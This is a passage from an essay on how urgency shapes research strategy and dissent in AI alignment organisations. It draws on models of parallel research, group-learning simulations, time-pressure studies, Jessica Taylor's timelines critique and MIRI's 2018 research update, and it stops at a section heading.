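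A deadline can move an organisation from one of these cases to another. Suppose a direction needs eight researcher-years of work before it levels off. With two years left, four people can do that work, so a staff of ten can fully develop two directions. With less than about ten months left, all ten people together could not finish the work on even one, so the organisation should concentrate on a single direction.

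If an alternative method needs a critical mass of researchers, a single person who leaves the popular method to work on it achieves almost nothing alone. Kitcher argues that laboratory directors can solve this by moving several people at once, and he counts this "local autocracy" as an advantage for exploration. A leader with the authority to put everyone on her best bet could also send a large enough group to an alternative.

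For a choice between rival theories, Kitcher includes the value of acting at once. If everyone immediately develops the theory that turns out to be true, the community gains u₁, and if everyone develops the false one, it loses u₁. If it gives both theories enough people and this settles the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, adding up to 1, and let p be the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is better when:

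p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and p is 0.5, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, u₂ would have to be larger than u₁, which Kitcher's set-up rules out. Urgency lowers u₂ relative to u₁, because settling a dispute is worth less if it happens late. But if leaders can barely tell which theory is better, u₂ has to fall a long way before they should stop dividing their people.

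Kitcher acknowledges that his models simplify a great deal. The community divides its researchers among methods once and doesn't move them in response to early results. In the main models, everyone also agrees on how promising each method is, and in the story of the molecule, everyone can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers lack that agreement, and they can't count on everyone recognising a correct answer.

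### Nelson on parallel research and development

A buyer that can pay for extra teams faces a different problem from an organisation with a fixed staff. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum by the economist Richard Nelson (1959), modelled how many competing projects such a buyer should run in the early, cheaper stages of development. Parallel projects made most sense when the buyer wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply.

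He developed the idea in a 1961 article. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines that article's main example. In the example, an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows how hard its design will be to finish. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good design if it finds one.

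Scherer added another possibility, which is to build one prototype, abandon it if it is bad, and then try the next. The averages are:

| Strategy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second reduces the chance of having to finish a bad design. Three are best if each month of delay costs $1 million, and four become better than three once that cost exceeds about $2.2 million.

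A fixed deadline makes the case for parallel work even clearer. If the fighter had to be ready within 45 months, only a good design would arrive in time. The chance of having a good design would be 40% with one prototype, 64% with two and 78% with three. Urgency is a reason to explore more designs at once in this example, whereas it was a reason to explore less in the two-month trial because the team had to stop its usual work to try something new.

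*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends running more projects in parallel and spending faster on each when time matters. A wealthy AI company might have the money to do this. A nonprofit with ten researchers who are hard to replace would have to take people from one project to staff another, so each project might take longer.

Nelson's example also works only if the prototypes reveal, after 20 months, which designs are good. If they revealed nothing, choosing among three would be no better than choosing one at random. An alignment trial of that length might reveal much less than a prototype does.

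Scherer criticised the example for ignoring the option of trying designs one after another. This is the cheapest method when there is plenty of time, because the buyer pays for another prototype only if the previous one was bad. He found that the best schedules often combine parallel and sequential trials. In one of his calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the buyer wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping when one works. A buyer who has found nothing should try more projects as the deadline approaches, unlike the gambler, who explores less.

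The best-known real case is the search for a way to produce material for the atomic bomb. American authorities initially supported five methods, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, centrifuges were among the two most promising, but they proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. If they had backed only centrifuges in 1941, they would have spent much of the war discovering their mistake.

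This is good evidence that people under great time pressure can have sound reasons to pursue several methods. It is weaker evidence about how often the strategy works, because Scherer knows of no systematic count of its use. The bomb project also had resources that very few research organisations have, and its leaders could tell whether a method had produced the material they needed.

### March on learning within an organisation

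Organisations may also explore too little without deciding to. March (1991) argues in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that the returns from exploration are less certain and come later than those from exploitation. An organisation gets better at whatever it does often, which makes the alternatives less attractive. It can become so good at an inferior activity that it never learns a better one.

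A team that has worked on one alignment direction for five years has built up software, habits and experienced people for it. If a two-month trial of another direction goes badly, that may be because the direction is poor or because the team is new to it. A leader who judges both directions by their current output will tend to favour the old one.

March used a simulation to study how an organisation and its members learn from each other. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of the 50 members starts with true beliefs about some facts, false beliefs about others and no opinion on the rest, while the organisation starts with no official beliefs. In each period, members adopt the official beliefs with some probability, and the official beliefs change to reflect those of members who have more facts right than the organisation does. Nobody observes reality directly. March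 ran the simulation 80 times for each setting.

When people adopted the official view quickly, they agreed sooner but ended up knowing less. The organisation could learn only from people who disagreed with its official view, and fast learners gave up their different beliefs before it could learn from the good ones. Final knowledge was highest when people adopted the official view slowly and the official view changed quickly in response to the best-informed people.

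In mixed groups, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained more knowledge from it before the group reached agreement. Individuals therefore have little reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation needs some people who do. When people adopted official beliefs quickly, moderate staff turnover also improved the official view. The new recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different. March pointed out that hiring people who already share the organisation's beliefs would greatly reduce this benefit.

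The simulation has no deadline, but for an organisation that must act within months, faster agreement might be worth some loss of accuracy. The simulation also leaves out much of what researchers do, since they can run experiments as well as copy each other's beliefs. March's result is a reason to keep different opinions for a while, but it doesn't show how many months that should be.

March also modelled competition in which only first place counts. An organisation with one rival benefits from raising its average performance, and how much its results vary makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variation matters more, because only an unusually good result will win. Several independent projects can then be better than one coordinated effort, even if their average result is lower. This applies to alignment to the extent that researchers need one very good solution and can ignore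 the failures. Where a failed project could do serious harm, more variation may be a disadvantage.

### Zollman on temporary disagreement

A group can abandon a good idea too early, as researchers did with the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier reports of them were due to contamination. Most researchers then dropped the theory, but his staining method did not show these bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and they received a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

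The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied such mistakes with simulations published in 2007 and 2010. As Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) describe them in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods she currently thinks is better. She updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, so nobody learns about a method that nobody uses. In Zollman's main cases, the better method succeeds 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, so a run of bad luck can easily make the better one look worse.

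Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster but were more likely to agree on the worse method. An unlucky result for the better method reached everyone, so the whole group could abandon it at once. In a ring, where each scientist saw only two colleagues' results, some kept using the better method long enough for the others to discover their mistake. Giving scientists stronger initial beliefs had a similar effect. But when scientists both held extreme beliefs and shared little information, they often failed to agree within the simulation's 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group benefits from diversity of belief that lasts long enough to prevent a hasty choice and then ends.

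Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that sharing less helped only when learning was hard, meaning that the group and each batch of results were small and the methods were very similar. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sharing less fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

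The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank in large groups, while its delay grew. When 100 scientists all shared their results with each other, the group chose the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. In a ring, the group always chose the better method but took 1,977 rounds. For anyone with a deadline, the extra 0.88 percentage points would not be worth waiting almost a hundred times as long.

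Alignment research looks like one of the hard cases, since the field is fairly small and good evidence about rival directions is scarce. The original result is therefore more relevant to it than to a field with thousands of laboratories and quick experiments. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are so simplified that nobody can say with confidence which real communities they describe. They treat the simulations as showing a possibility that deserves further study. Zollman (2025) is similarly cautious and describes no simple relationship between how a group communicates and whether its beliefs are good.

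The case for temporary disagreement is stronger than the case for sharing less information. Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups needed a period of diverse beliefs in all the models they discussed. Later work has found ways to produce this diversity besides sharing less information. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available, because the members of the latter groups became alike too soon.

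*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that a community with too much disagreement may be slow to adopt a successful theory after finding it. This delay does more harm when a deadline is close. A ten-year project can leave two rival directions open for several years, but a team with one year has to choose much sooner if it wants to use the better one.

Rosenstock and colleagues think that groups facing hard problems have better options than hiding results. Such groups can require more data before abandoning a theory, or have some people keep investigating the less promising one. Rosenstock and colleagues also re-examined simulations in which groups of eight scientists sometimes tried the method that looked worse. When the scientists did this 5% of the time, those connected in a ring did better than those who shared everything. At 35%, those who shared everything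 did better, because they were still collecting evidence on both methods and everyone could use it. As in the other simulations, how the scientists communicated mattered little once the better method was easy to recognise.

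## How urgency raises the cost of dissent and exploratory work

An organisation can try an alternative only if somebody proposes it, and that person usually bears the burden. She may lose a week of her own work, a colleague's goodwill or a promotion, while everyone benefits if she is right. Showing that a trial is worthwhile is of little use if the people who know about a promising direction keep quiet. A belief that the deadline is close adds to the burden of speaking up in several ways. Some of these are sensible responses to having little time, so the harm depends on how far an organisation takes them.

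### Arguing with the plan

Suppose a researcher asks at a weekly meeting whether the assumption behind the team's main project still holds. The discussion runs over, and the director remarks that ten people have just lost an hour each with only a year to go. Everyone can see that loss, but they can see the work a good objection saves only if the team accepts the objection. People who raise doubts therefore soon look like people who waste time, and after a few such meetings the researcher stops asking.

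The director has counted only the time the discussion takes. Ten people who each work 150 hours a month have 18,000 working hours in a year. If a flaw in the plan would waste half of them, a one-hour discussion among all ten people is worth holding if it has more than about a 0.11% chance of exposing the flaw. With one month left, that threshold rises to about 1.3%, which is still low. Repeating the same argument every week without new evidence is harder to defend, because each repetition takes another ten working hours and is less likely than the last to change anyone's mind.

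In *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, doctors in training reported that busy ward rounds left them less time to question a group's decisions. One listed the morning's fixed appointments and concluded, "Your time will not allow you to argue". Residents also described pressure to discharge patients quickly, including from case managers who asked why a patient had been in hospital so long. These are the residents' own impressions, so they can't show how often a challenge would have changed a patient's treatment.

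Leaders have a reason to cut some arguments short. *Convergence to consensus in heterogeneous groups and the emergence of informal leadership* models groups of up to a few tens of people who start with different preferences. In each conversation, the listener moves towards the speaker's position, and moves further if she is agreeable or the speaker is persuasive. Reaching agreement this way takes a long time, which may help explain why people so often leave decisions to a hierarchy. But the model measures how fast a group agrees, and a persuasive speaker speeds up agreement even if her research plan is bad.

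Disagreement can also look like a danger to the mission. If people believe that their work may decide whether humanity survives, a colleague who spreads doubt seems to be putting lives at risk, because doubt reduces effort. For example, a researcher at a nonprofit that is about to ask a donor for two more years of funding might tell the donor's adviser over lunch that she doesn't expect dangerous AI before 2040. In a calmer organisation, this would be an ordinary difference of opinion. Here, a colleague might question her loyalty instead of her forecast, by asking whether she understands what will happen if the grant falls through.

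He may be right to worry, since grants do fall through. But the donor is paying partly for the staff's honest judgement, and would want to know that some of them doubt the deadline.

Other staff keep quiet because they trust someone else's forecast more than their own. Suppose a director predicted the rapid progress of chatbots years before most people did. His colleagues reasonably give weight to his timeline. They then give the same weight to his opinion about which alignment research will work, although his success with chatbots is poor evidence that he is right about alignment. An engineer whose own tests suggest a longer timeline assumes she has missed something and doesn't mention her results, so the director hears no objections and becomes more confident.

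The director may also overestimate how much support he has. If twenty people estimate a date independently and make errors of similar size, the error in their average is typically less than a quarter of one person's error. If one of the twenty is the director and the rest copy him, the average is his estimate. A director who wants to know what his staff think about timelines should therefore ask them before giving his own view.

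### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised a harsher version of these worries in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that incentives push AGI forecasts towards early dates, and that the treatment of critics makes the forecasts hard to correct.

One incentive is money, because a leader who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project could achieve something worth that much, and AI projects matter more if advanced AI is close. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, had predicted a simulation of a human brain within ten years, which did not happen.

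Fear of rivals can also create urgency. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build artificial intelligence with large parallel computers. Alarmed American companies formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a big programme, partly in response. Ten years later the Japanese project had missed many of its goals. Some American computer scientists then told the New York Times privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support.

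Both cases show that an optimistic or alarming forecast can attract money and still be wrong. Taylor picked them as examples of failure, so they can't show how often this happens.

Her evidence about critics is more relevant to dissent. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the time were not enough for general intelligence. He later recalled that AI colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who disagreed with Dreyfus, made a point of eating with him in public.

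Taylor's more recent example was Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, lacked ways to represent causes or make logical inferences. In 2018 he pointed out that a leading researcher now seemed to agree with him. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, replied that he and others had long been making the same point and were trying to do something about it instead of criticising those who don't. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were.

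Taylor objected that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to offer. A rule that critics must bring their own solution also distorts what people hear. It allows people to speak if they think the problem has a quick solution they can propose, but not if they think nobody knows how to solve it, although the second view is the one that should lengthen the forecast.

Urgency makes it sound fair to require that critics offer an alternative. Suppose a researcher tells her director that the team's test for deception would miss any model clever enough to recognise the test. He replies that they have eighteen months left and asks what she would use instead. She would need three months to design a better test, and he won't give her the time, so he keeps the old one and the discussion ends. Yet he could act on her criticism immediately by trusting the test less, postponing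 a release that depends on it, or asking somebody else to look for a replacement.

The exchange about Marcus is weak evidence that AI researchers were protecting short timelines. Lipton wrote to Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus. Taylor added a note to the essay. She also explained that she wasn't accusing Marcus's critics of promoting short timelines, since some promoted long ones. She claimed that their rules for criticism helped short timelines persist anyway.

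The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam". Taylor had said she didn't think most people were consciously lying, and that much of the distortion came from motivated reasoning they didn't notice. Alexander thought it wrong to use words like "lie" for honest reports of biased reasoning, and argued in a post called "Against Lie Inflation" that such a broad definition would make nearly everyone a liar. Taylor replied that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its organiser admits to himself what he is doing.

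Alexander's distinction is useful for dissent inside an organisation. If an employee says that a forecast may be too early because the organisation depends on it for funding, her colleagues can check the reasoning, but if she calls the forecast a scam, they will probably argue about whether she should have said so.

Alexander's other main objection was that incentives can bias people towards either short or long timelines. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in nonprofits, so he could infer little about them from the commercial motives of technology executives. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. If critics could find examples of bias whichever side was right, he argued, those examples shouldn't change anyone's mind. He suggested a structured comparison, perhaps by surveying AI researchers about what they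 would feel uncomfortable saying.

Other readers described incentives in both directions. One pointed out that nonprofits and universities gain from describing a technology as dangerous, because people then seek their advice. Another said that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom remembered when inflated hopes had led funding to collapse. Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written an equally compelling essay about pressure towards long timelines.

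Alexander is right that a list of incentives can't establish when AGI will arrive, but an organisation can still use Taylor's argument to examine itself. If a nonprofit raises money by warning of a five-year deadline, its staff know they have an incentive to favour short timelines, whatever incentives professors have.

AI progress since 2019 has weakened the technical side of Taylor's case. She saw little merit in the technical arguments that AGI was likely to come soon, though she didn't rule out its arrival within 20 years. That period ends in 2039, a year after even Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world. One commenter on the essay admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the people who talked AI up had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

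### Secret reasons for a deadline

Taylor's essay opens with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, fearing that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor also reported that a respected person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, saying that more thinking about them might speed up AGI.

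Secrecy can have the same effect on employees as on the public. Suppose a new engineer hears from her manager that "people who have seen the internal results" expect dangerous AI within three years. The public evidence she knows suggests ten. When she says so, her manager replies that she would agree if she saw the results. She can't check this, so she must either accept the three-year estimate or appear to call her colleagues dishonest. She drops a five-year project she had hoped to propose.

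People may also imagine that secret reasons are better than they are. One of Taylor's readers gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, which was officially justified as a way to save money. The figures didn't support this, but Soviet officials assumed the Americans were rational, so they inferred a hidden use and built a similar craft. An employee who assumes that her leaders have good private reasons can make the same mistake.

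The same reader defended some secrecy, comparing the subject to early discussion of whether nuclear weapons were possible. If someone expects AGI soon because two known techniques would work well together, explaining this could encourage somebody to combine them. Secrecy may also skew public debate towards later dates than the evidence justifies, because people with private reasons to expect early AI can't publish a full answer to sceptics.

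Leaders can partly solve this by publishing their probability distribution and saying roughly how much of it depends on private evidence. A leader might say that the public evidence alone gives a 30% chance of dangerous AI within five years, and that confidential results raise her estimate to 50%. Her staff can then argue about the 30% and decide how far to trust her on the increase. If they don't trust her, someone both sides respect could examine the confidential results and report whether they support it.

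### Work that pays off late

Exploratory work can lose support even when nobody objects to it. Suppose a manager reviews two employees every six months. Ana has finished four tests of the company's current model, and the product team has used all of them. Ben has found that two of three approaches to a new theory lead nowhere, and he thinks the remaining one needs another year. Both may have worked equally well, but the manager can see what Ana has achieved and has to guess about Ben. If she expects dangerous AI in two years, Ben's extra year would take up half the time she thinks is left. She moves him to testing models, and junior colleagues learn not to start projects like his.

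This worsens the disadvantage March described, which is that exploration produces results later and less reliably than familiar work. The manager may be right to move Ben, but if she compares only finished results, she will favour Ana's work even when Ben's has the higher expected value.

Slow work can also be more urgent than quick work. One reader of Taylor's essay explained this with a kitchen example. Somebody wants coffee in 15 minutes and bread in an hour. The coffee takes 10 minutes, so it can wait for five, but the bread will be late unless the oven goes on now. Similarly, a research direction that takes four and a half years and has to finish within five can wait only six months, while a one-month test that the team needs within a year can wait eleven months. The argument doesn't apply to a project that would miss the deadline even if it started now.

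Exploratory work needs more help from colleagues too. Suppose Ben writes a draft that uses mathematics unfamiliar to the rest of his team. One colleague could check it, but she would need three days to learn the notation and read the proofs. She has a release in three weeks, so she puts the draft aside. An error goes unnoticed for four months while Ben builds on it. When the results turn out badly, the director concludes that the research direction was poor, although an early review might have saved it.

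Researchers in a hurry also have less reason to seek review outside their own circle. The journalist Celia Ford described this in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, December 2025). Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told her that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel that "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years outside frontier AI.

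Hilton was describing an attitude and didn't estimate how many people share it. Haste is only one reason safety researchers avoid established venues. According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed in 2023 the explanations that researchers outside universities had given him. They said that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write papers, but also that they didn't know how to write them and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Commercial caution adds to the problem in companies. A former OpenAI employee said the company's checks on publications discouraged people from pursuing projects they might never get permission to publish.

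Researchers who skip conferences can still get criticism by posting papers online before formal review, and the forum LessWrong hosts detailed discussions with quick replies. Formal review in computer science is often bad, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. But the forum's readers mostly belong to the same community as the writers, so they may share the assumptions that most need checking. Isolation can also waste time. Ford reports that language-technology researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because they think the newcomers tend to reinvent existing methods.

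Hiring can narrow an organisation's work even further. Alex Altair, who was choosing applicants for his research team Dovetail, said it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A close deadline makes the time saved more valuable. A director with one vacancy and a year of funding might have two applicants. The first worked with two of the staff last summer, agrees with the plan and could start on Monday. The second is a statistician who doubts the plan's main assumption and would need three months to learn the field. The director reasonably chooses the first. If she fills the next five vacancies in the same way, she may end up with no staff who would question that assumption.

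There are many strangers to consider. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years.

Ford concludes that research is concentrated in a few clusters rather than spread widely. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Directions do fall out of favour, and in the week of Ford's article, Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back some of its work in that area. Still, a researcher with an unfashionable idea has few donors to ask, because a small group funds much of the field. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer.

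### Experiments on groups short of time

In 1991, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster tested how groups treat a dissenting member when time is short. They observed groups of Israeli scouts trying to agree on the location of a camp. In some groups, a person secretly working with the researchers argued against the majority. The other scouts rejected this dissenter more strongly under time pressure. Exposing groups to unpleasant noise produced the same reaction.

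The noise result suggests that groups don't reject dissenters only to save time, since noise doesn't shorten the time available. In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster proposed that people sometimes want a definite answer, whatever it is, and then tend to settle on one as soon as possible and keep it as long as they can. On this account, a team with a deadline may resent an objection mainly because it reopens a question they had been relieved to close.

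The experiment is good evidence that time pressure can make people harsher to a dissenter. But choosing a campsite is partly a matter of taste, and the result concerns how the scouts treated one another, so it can't show whether they chose worse sites. A researcher also has more to lose by speaking up than a scout does, because she has to keep working for years with the colleagues she annoys, while a scout can avoid the group after the meeting.

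*Deviant but desirable* argues that people are less likely to reject a dissenter when they believe members of their group should voice different opinions. Many alignment researchers say they value open argument, which may give a critic more protection than the scouts' dissenter had. But a critic can lose this protection in an organisation that welcomes technical disputes and treats doubts about the deadline as disloyal.

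Time pressure also affects what groups pay attention to. In 1992, Steven Karau and Janice Kelly gave groups too little, about enough or more than enough time for a task. Groups performed best under moderate pressure and spent less effort on social interaction as the pressure rose. Their explanation, which they reviewed in *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004), is that pressure narrows a group's attention. At first members ignore distractions and do better, but under more pressure they also ignore useful information and skip conversations that help them coordinate.

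A moderate deadline may therefore help an alignment team stop drifting, but the experiment doesn't show how many months would count as moderate. It also varied pressure by changing the time allowed, so the groups under the most pressure may have performed poorly partly because they had too little time, rather than because they felt rushed.

Later evidence is mixed. *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* tested groups on logic problems under three levels of time pressure. The quality of their work differed between all three levels, but performance did not rise and then fall, contrary to Karau and Kelly's theory.

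*Group interaction and group decision-making* found that time pressure led to worse decisions only when group members began with a firm consensus on the wrong choice. Groups had to choose between drugs, and the researcher divided the information among their members. Taken together, the information always favoured the right drug, but what each member initially saw favoured the wrong one, either mildly or strongly enough to produce a firm consensus. Groups made better decisions when they knew which pieces of information only one member had.

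This experiment is closer to an alignment team's situation than the campsite is, because the group had a right answer and needed everyone's information to find it. An organisation that hires people who already agree with its plan creates the kind of strong consensus under which time pressure did harm in the experiment. When initial agreement is weaker, the experiment gives no reason to expect that time pressure alone will lead to a bad choice.

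Time pressure can even help with such tasks. Kelly and Karau (1999) unexpectedly found that groups under time pressure tended to solve a problem of this kind, and Bowman (2002) investigated that result in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*. The groups may have done well because people with little time skip minor points and exchange the facts that matter. But a group can do this only if somebody recognises which facts matter, which is much harder in alignment than in a short exercise about drugs.

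*The effects of individual time urgency on group polychronicity*, another laboratory study, examined 26 small groups. Groups with members who were especially conscious of time were more likely to do one task at a time, and did better on their main task. An organisation that wants to finish its leaders' preferred project may therefore benefit from having such people. But exploration is rarely anyone's main task, so the same people may keep putting it off.

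*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a review of this literature, concludes that time pressure generally makes performance worse, because people explore less and rely more on familiar methods. It also distinguishes performance from productivity. If a team writes an evaluation plan in one day that is 80% as good as the plan it would have written in four, the plan is worse, but the team has three days for something else. Deadlines are most useful for work like this, where an adequate result is enough, and less useful when a mistake in the plan could spoil everything that follows.

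Fear may push people in the same direction as haste. In 1966 John Darley reported that people conformed more when they expected electric shocks. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that organisations under threat consider less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on their best-practised responses, a pattern they called "threat-rigidity". They thought it could help against familiar threats, because the practised response was probably right, but would do harm when conditions had changed so much that the old response no longer worked.

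Their paper drew together earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations and proposed a theory for others to test. A company under financial threat can usually copy what worked for other companies in trouble. Nobody has yet dealt with AI far more capable than people, so their theory implies that an alignment organisation should be especially wary of relying on its habits. But fearing a shock within minutes is very different from believing that disaster may come in five years, and people may get used to living with that belief.

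### Time pressure and creative work

Studies of employees better reflect conditions in research organisations, because employees' projects last for months and their colleagues stay the same. In one of the best known, published in 2002, Teresa Amabile and colleagues collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. The employees rated each day's time pressure, and the researchers looked for signs of creative thinking in the entries. On days with the highest pressure rating, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on days with lower ratings, and the effect lasted beyond the day itself.

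People could still be creative under high pressure when they felt they were on a mission, understood why the work was urgent, and could concentrate on one activity for much of the day without interruptions. Alignment researchers often have that sense of mission, but whether they can concentrate depends on their managers. If the deadline brings extra meetings, changes of plan and requests for quick results, urgency probably makes their exploratory work worse.

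Pressure may not have caused all of the drop in creative thinking recorded in the diaries, because a project in crisis may both increase pressure and leave people with dull repair work. The study also measured creative thinking day by day, but an organisation deciding whether to keep a three-year direction needs to know whether pressure changes what people have discovered by the end of it.

Research on individual creativity has since produced conflicting results. In a study of 170 employees and 10 supervisors at a manufacturing company, creativity was highest at moderate time pressure, but only among employees who were open to new experiences and whose supervisors and colleagues supported creative work.

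Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, collected data from 342 pairs of supervisors and employees at three points in time. They found that time pressure reduced creativity through burnout and increased it through "job crafting", in which employees reshape their own work. The two effects could partly cancel out in a firm where people have some freedom. An organisation that assigns everyone a fixed task on the approach leadership thinks most promising may keep the burnout and lose much of the job crafting, though Yu and Wang did not test this. They measured creativity by supervisors' ratings, which may miss ideas that supervisors dislike or don't understand.

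None of these studies reproduces the deadline that staff at an alignment organisation face, which is uncertain, years away and, they believe, possibly catastrophic to miss. Researchers with three years left can think about an objection overnight, so they feel less pressure in any one conversation than participants in a laboratory experiment do. The pressure also lasts much longer, which makes the evidence on burnout more relevant to them than results from an experiment that ends after an hour.

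Their deadline also keeps moving. *Task context changes* reports two experiments in which an unexpected change in the time available or the workload disrupted teams' pace and made their results less creative. How much harm it did depended on when the change came. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier several times in 2026, and a team that rewrote its plans after every update would have gone through this disruption repeatedly. A director could avoid much of it by reviewing the schedule at fixed intervals, and otherwise only if a new forecast would change which projects can still finish in time.

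## MIRI from 2017: its reasons for haste, Jessica Taylor's account, and the replies

MIRI's leaders explained publicly why they were in a hurry, and a former researcher later described working for them. Few other alignment organisations offer both kinds of evidence. In November 2018 MIRI published an update by its executive director, Nate Soares, on its new research and its decision to keep most results private. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 until June 2017, published her account in October 2021. The two accounts describe neighbouring periods, since Taylor left 17 months before Soares's update appeared.

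### New research in a hurry

Soares wrote that "haste is essential". He thought AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it with brute-force methods that are hard to interpret. He gave no date and said he was quite uncertain about the deadline, but the recent pace of progress in machine learning had alarmed many of his colleagues.

MIRI's research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means replacing vague ideas with ones that people can reason about without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought the ideas of "optimisation" and of "aiming" an AI system at a goal were still confused. He also expected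 that researchers would have to clear up some confusions before starting on others. If he was right, hiring more people later can't fully make up for a late start, which is a reason to hurry even when the deadline is uncertain.

MIRI responded by opening new research directions while continuing its work on the mathematical theory of agents, which had been its agenda since 2014. In the new work, researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. They looked for a method that would be transparent and easier to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which improves a neural network's performance by adjusting it in small steps. They also tried to make parts of an AI system's reasoning transparent, and experimented with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

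Growth in donations let MIRI pay for new directions as well as the old one. It could also staff the new work with good engineers from many backgrounds, while the older agenda had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The older agenda therefore probably couldn't have used the engineers who joined the new work.

The directions had a lot in common, though, so pursuing several of them protected MIRI against few of the ways its leaders might be wrong. Soares told readers that if MIRI's earlier theory didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. The old and new work both assumed that researchers had to become less confused before they could align a powerful system, and that an AGI built on the principles of 2018 would be too opaque to align. If that was wrong, both would lose much of their value.

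The new directions came from the ideas of Soares, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and researcher Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had started an early version as an exploratory project about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would work out. MIRI's leaders later made it part of their best bet.

Soares also offered to fund, or help find funding for, "any deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment", even from people who didn't share MIRI's agenda. The offer is evidence that he wanted alternatives, but he didn't set aside a fixed share of money or staff for exploring them. MIRI would also decide which ideas were good and new enough, so researchers who thought its basic assumption was wrong would have had to persuade people who held it.

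Soares acknowledged that the new work gave little feedback. He expected most outsiders to regard it as academic and of no practical use. MIRI's staff judged progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Soares thought they had a history of successful results and that the new ideas were opening up promising questions. Still, leaders have the least reason to be confident that they have chosen the best direction when feedback is this weak.

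### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

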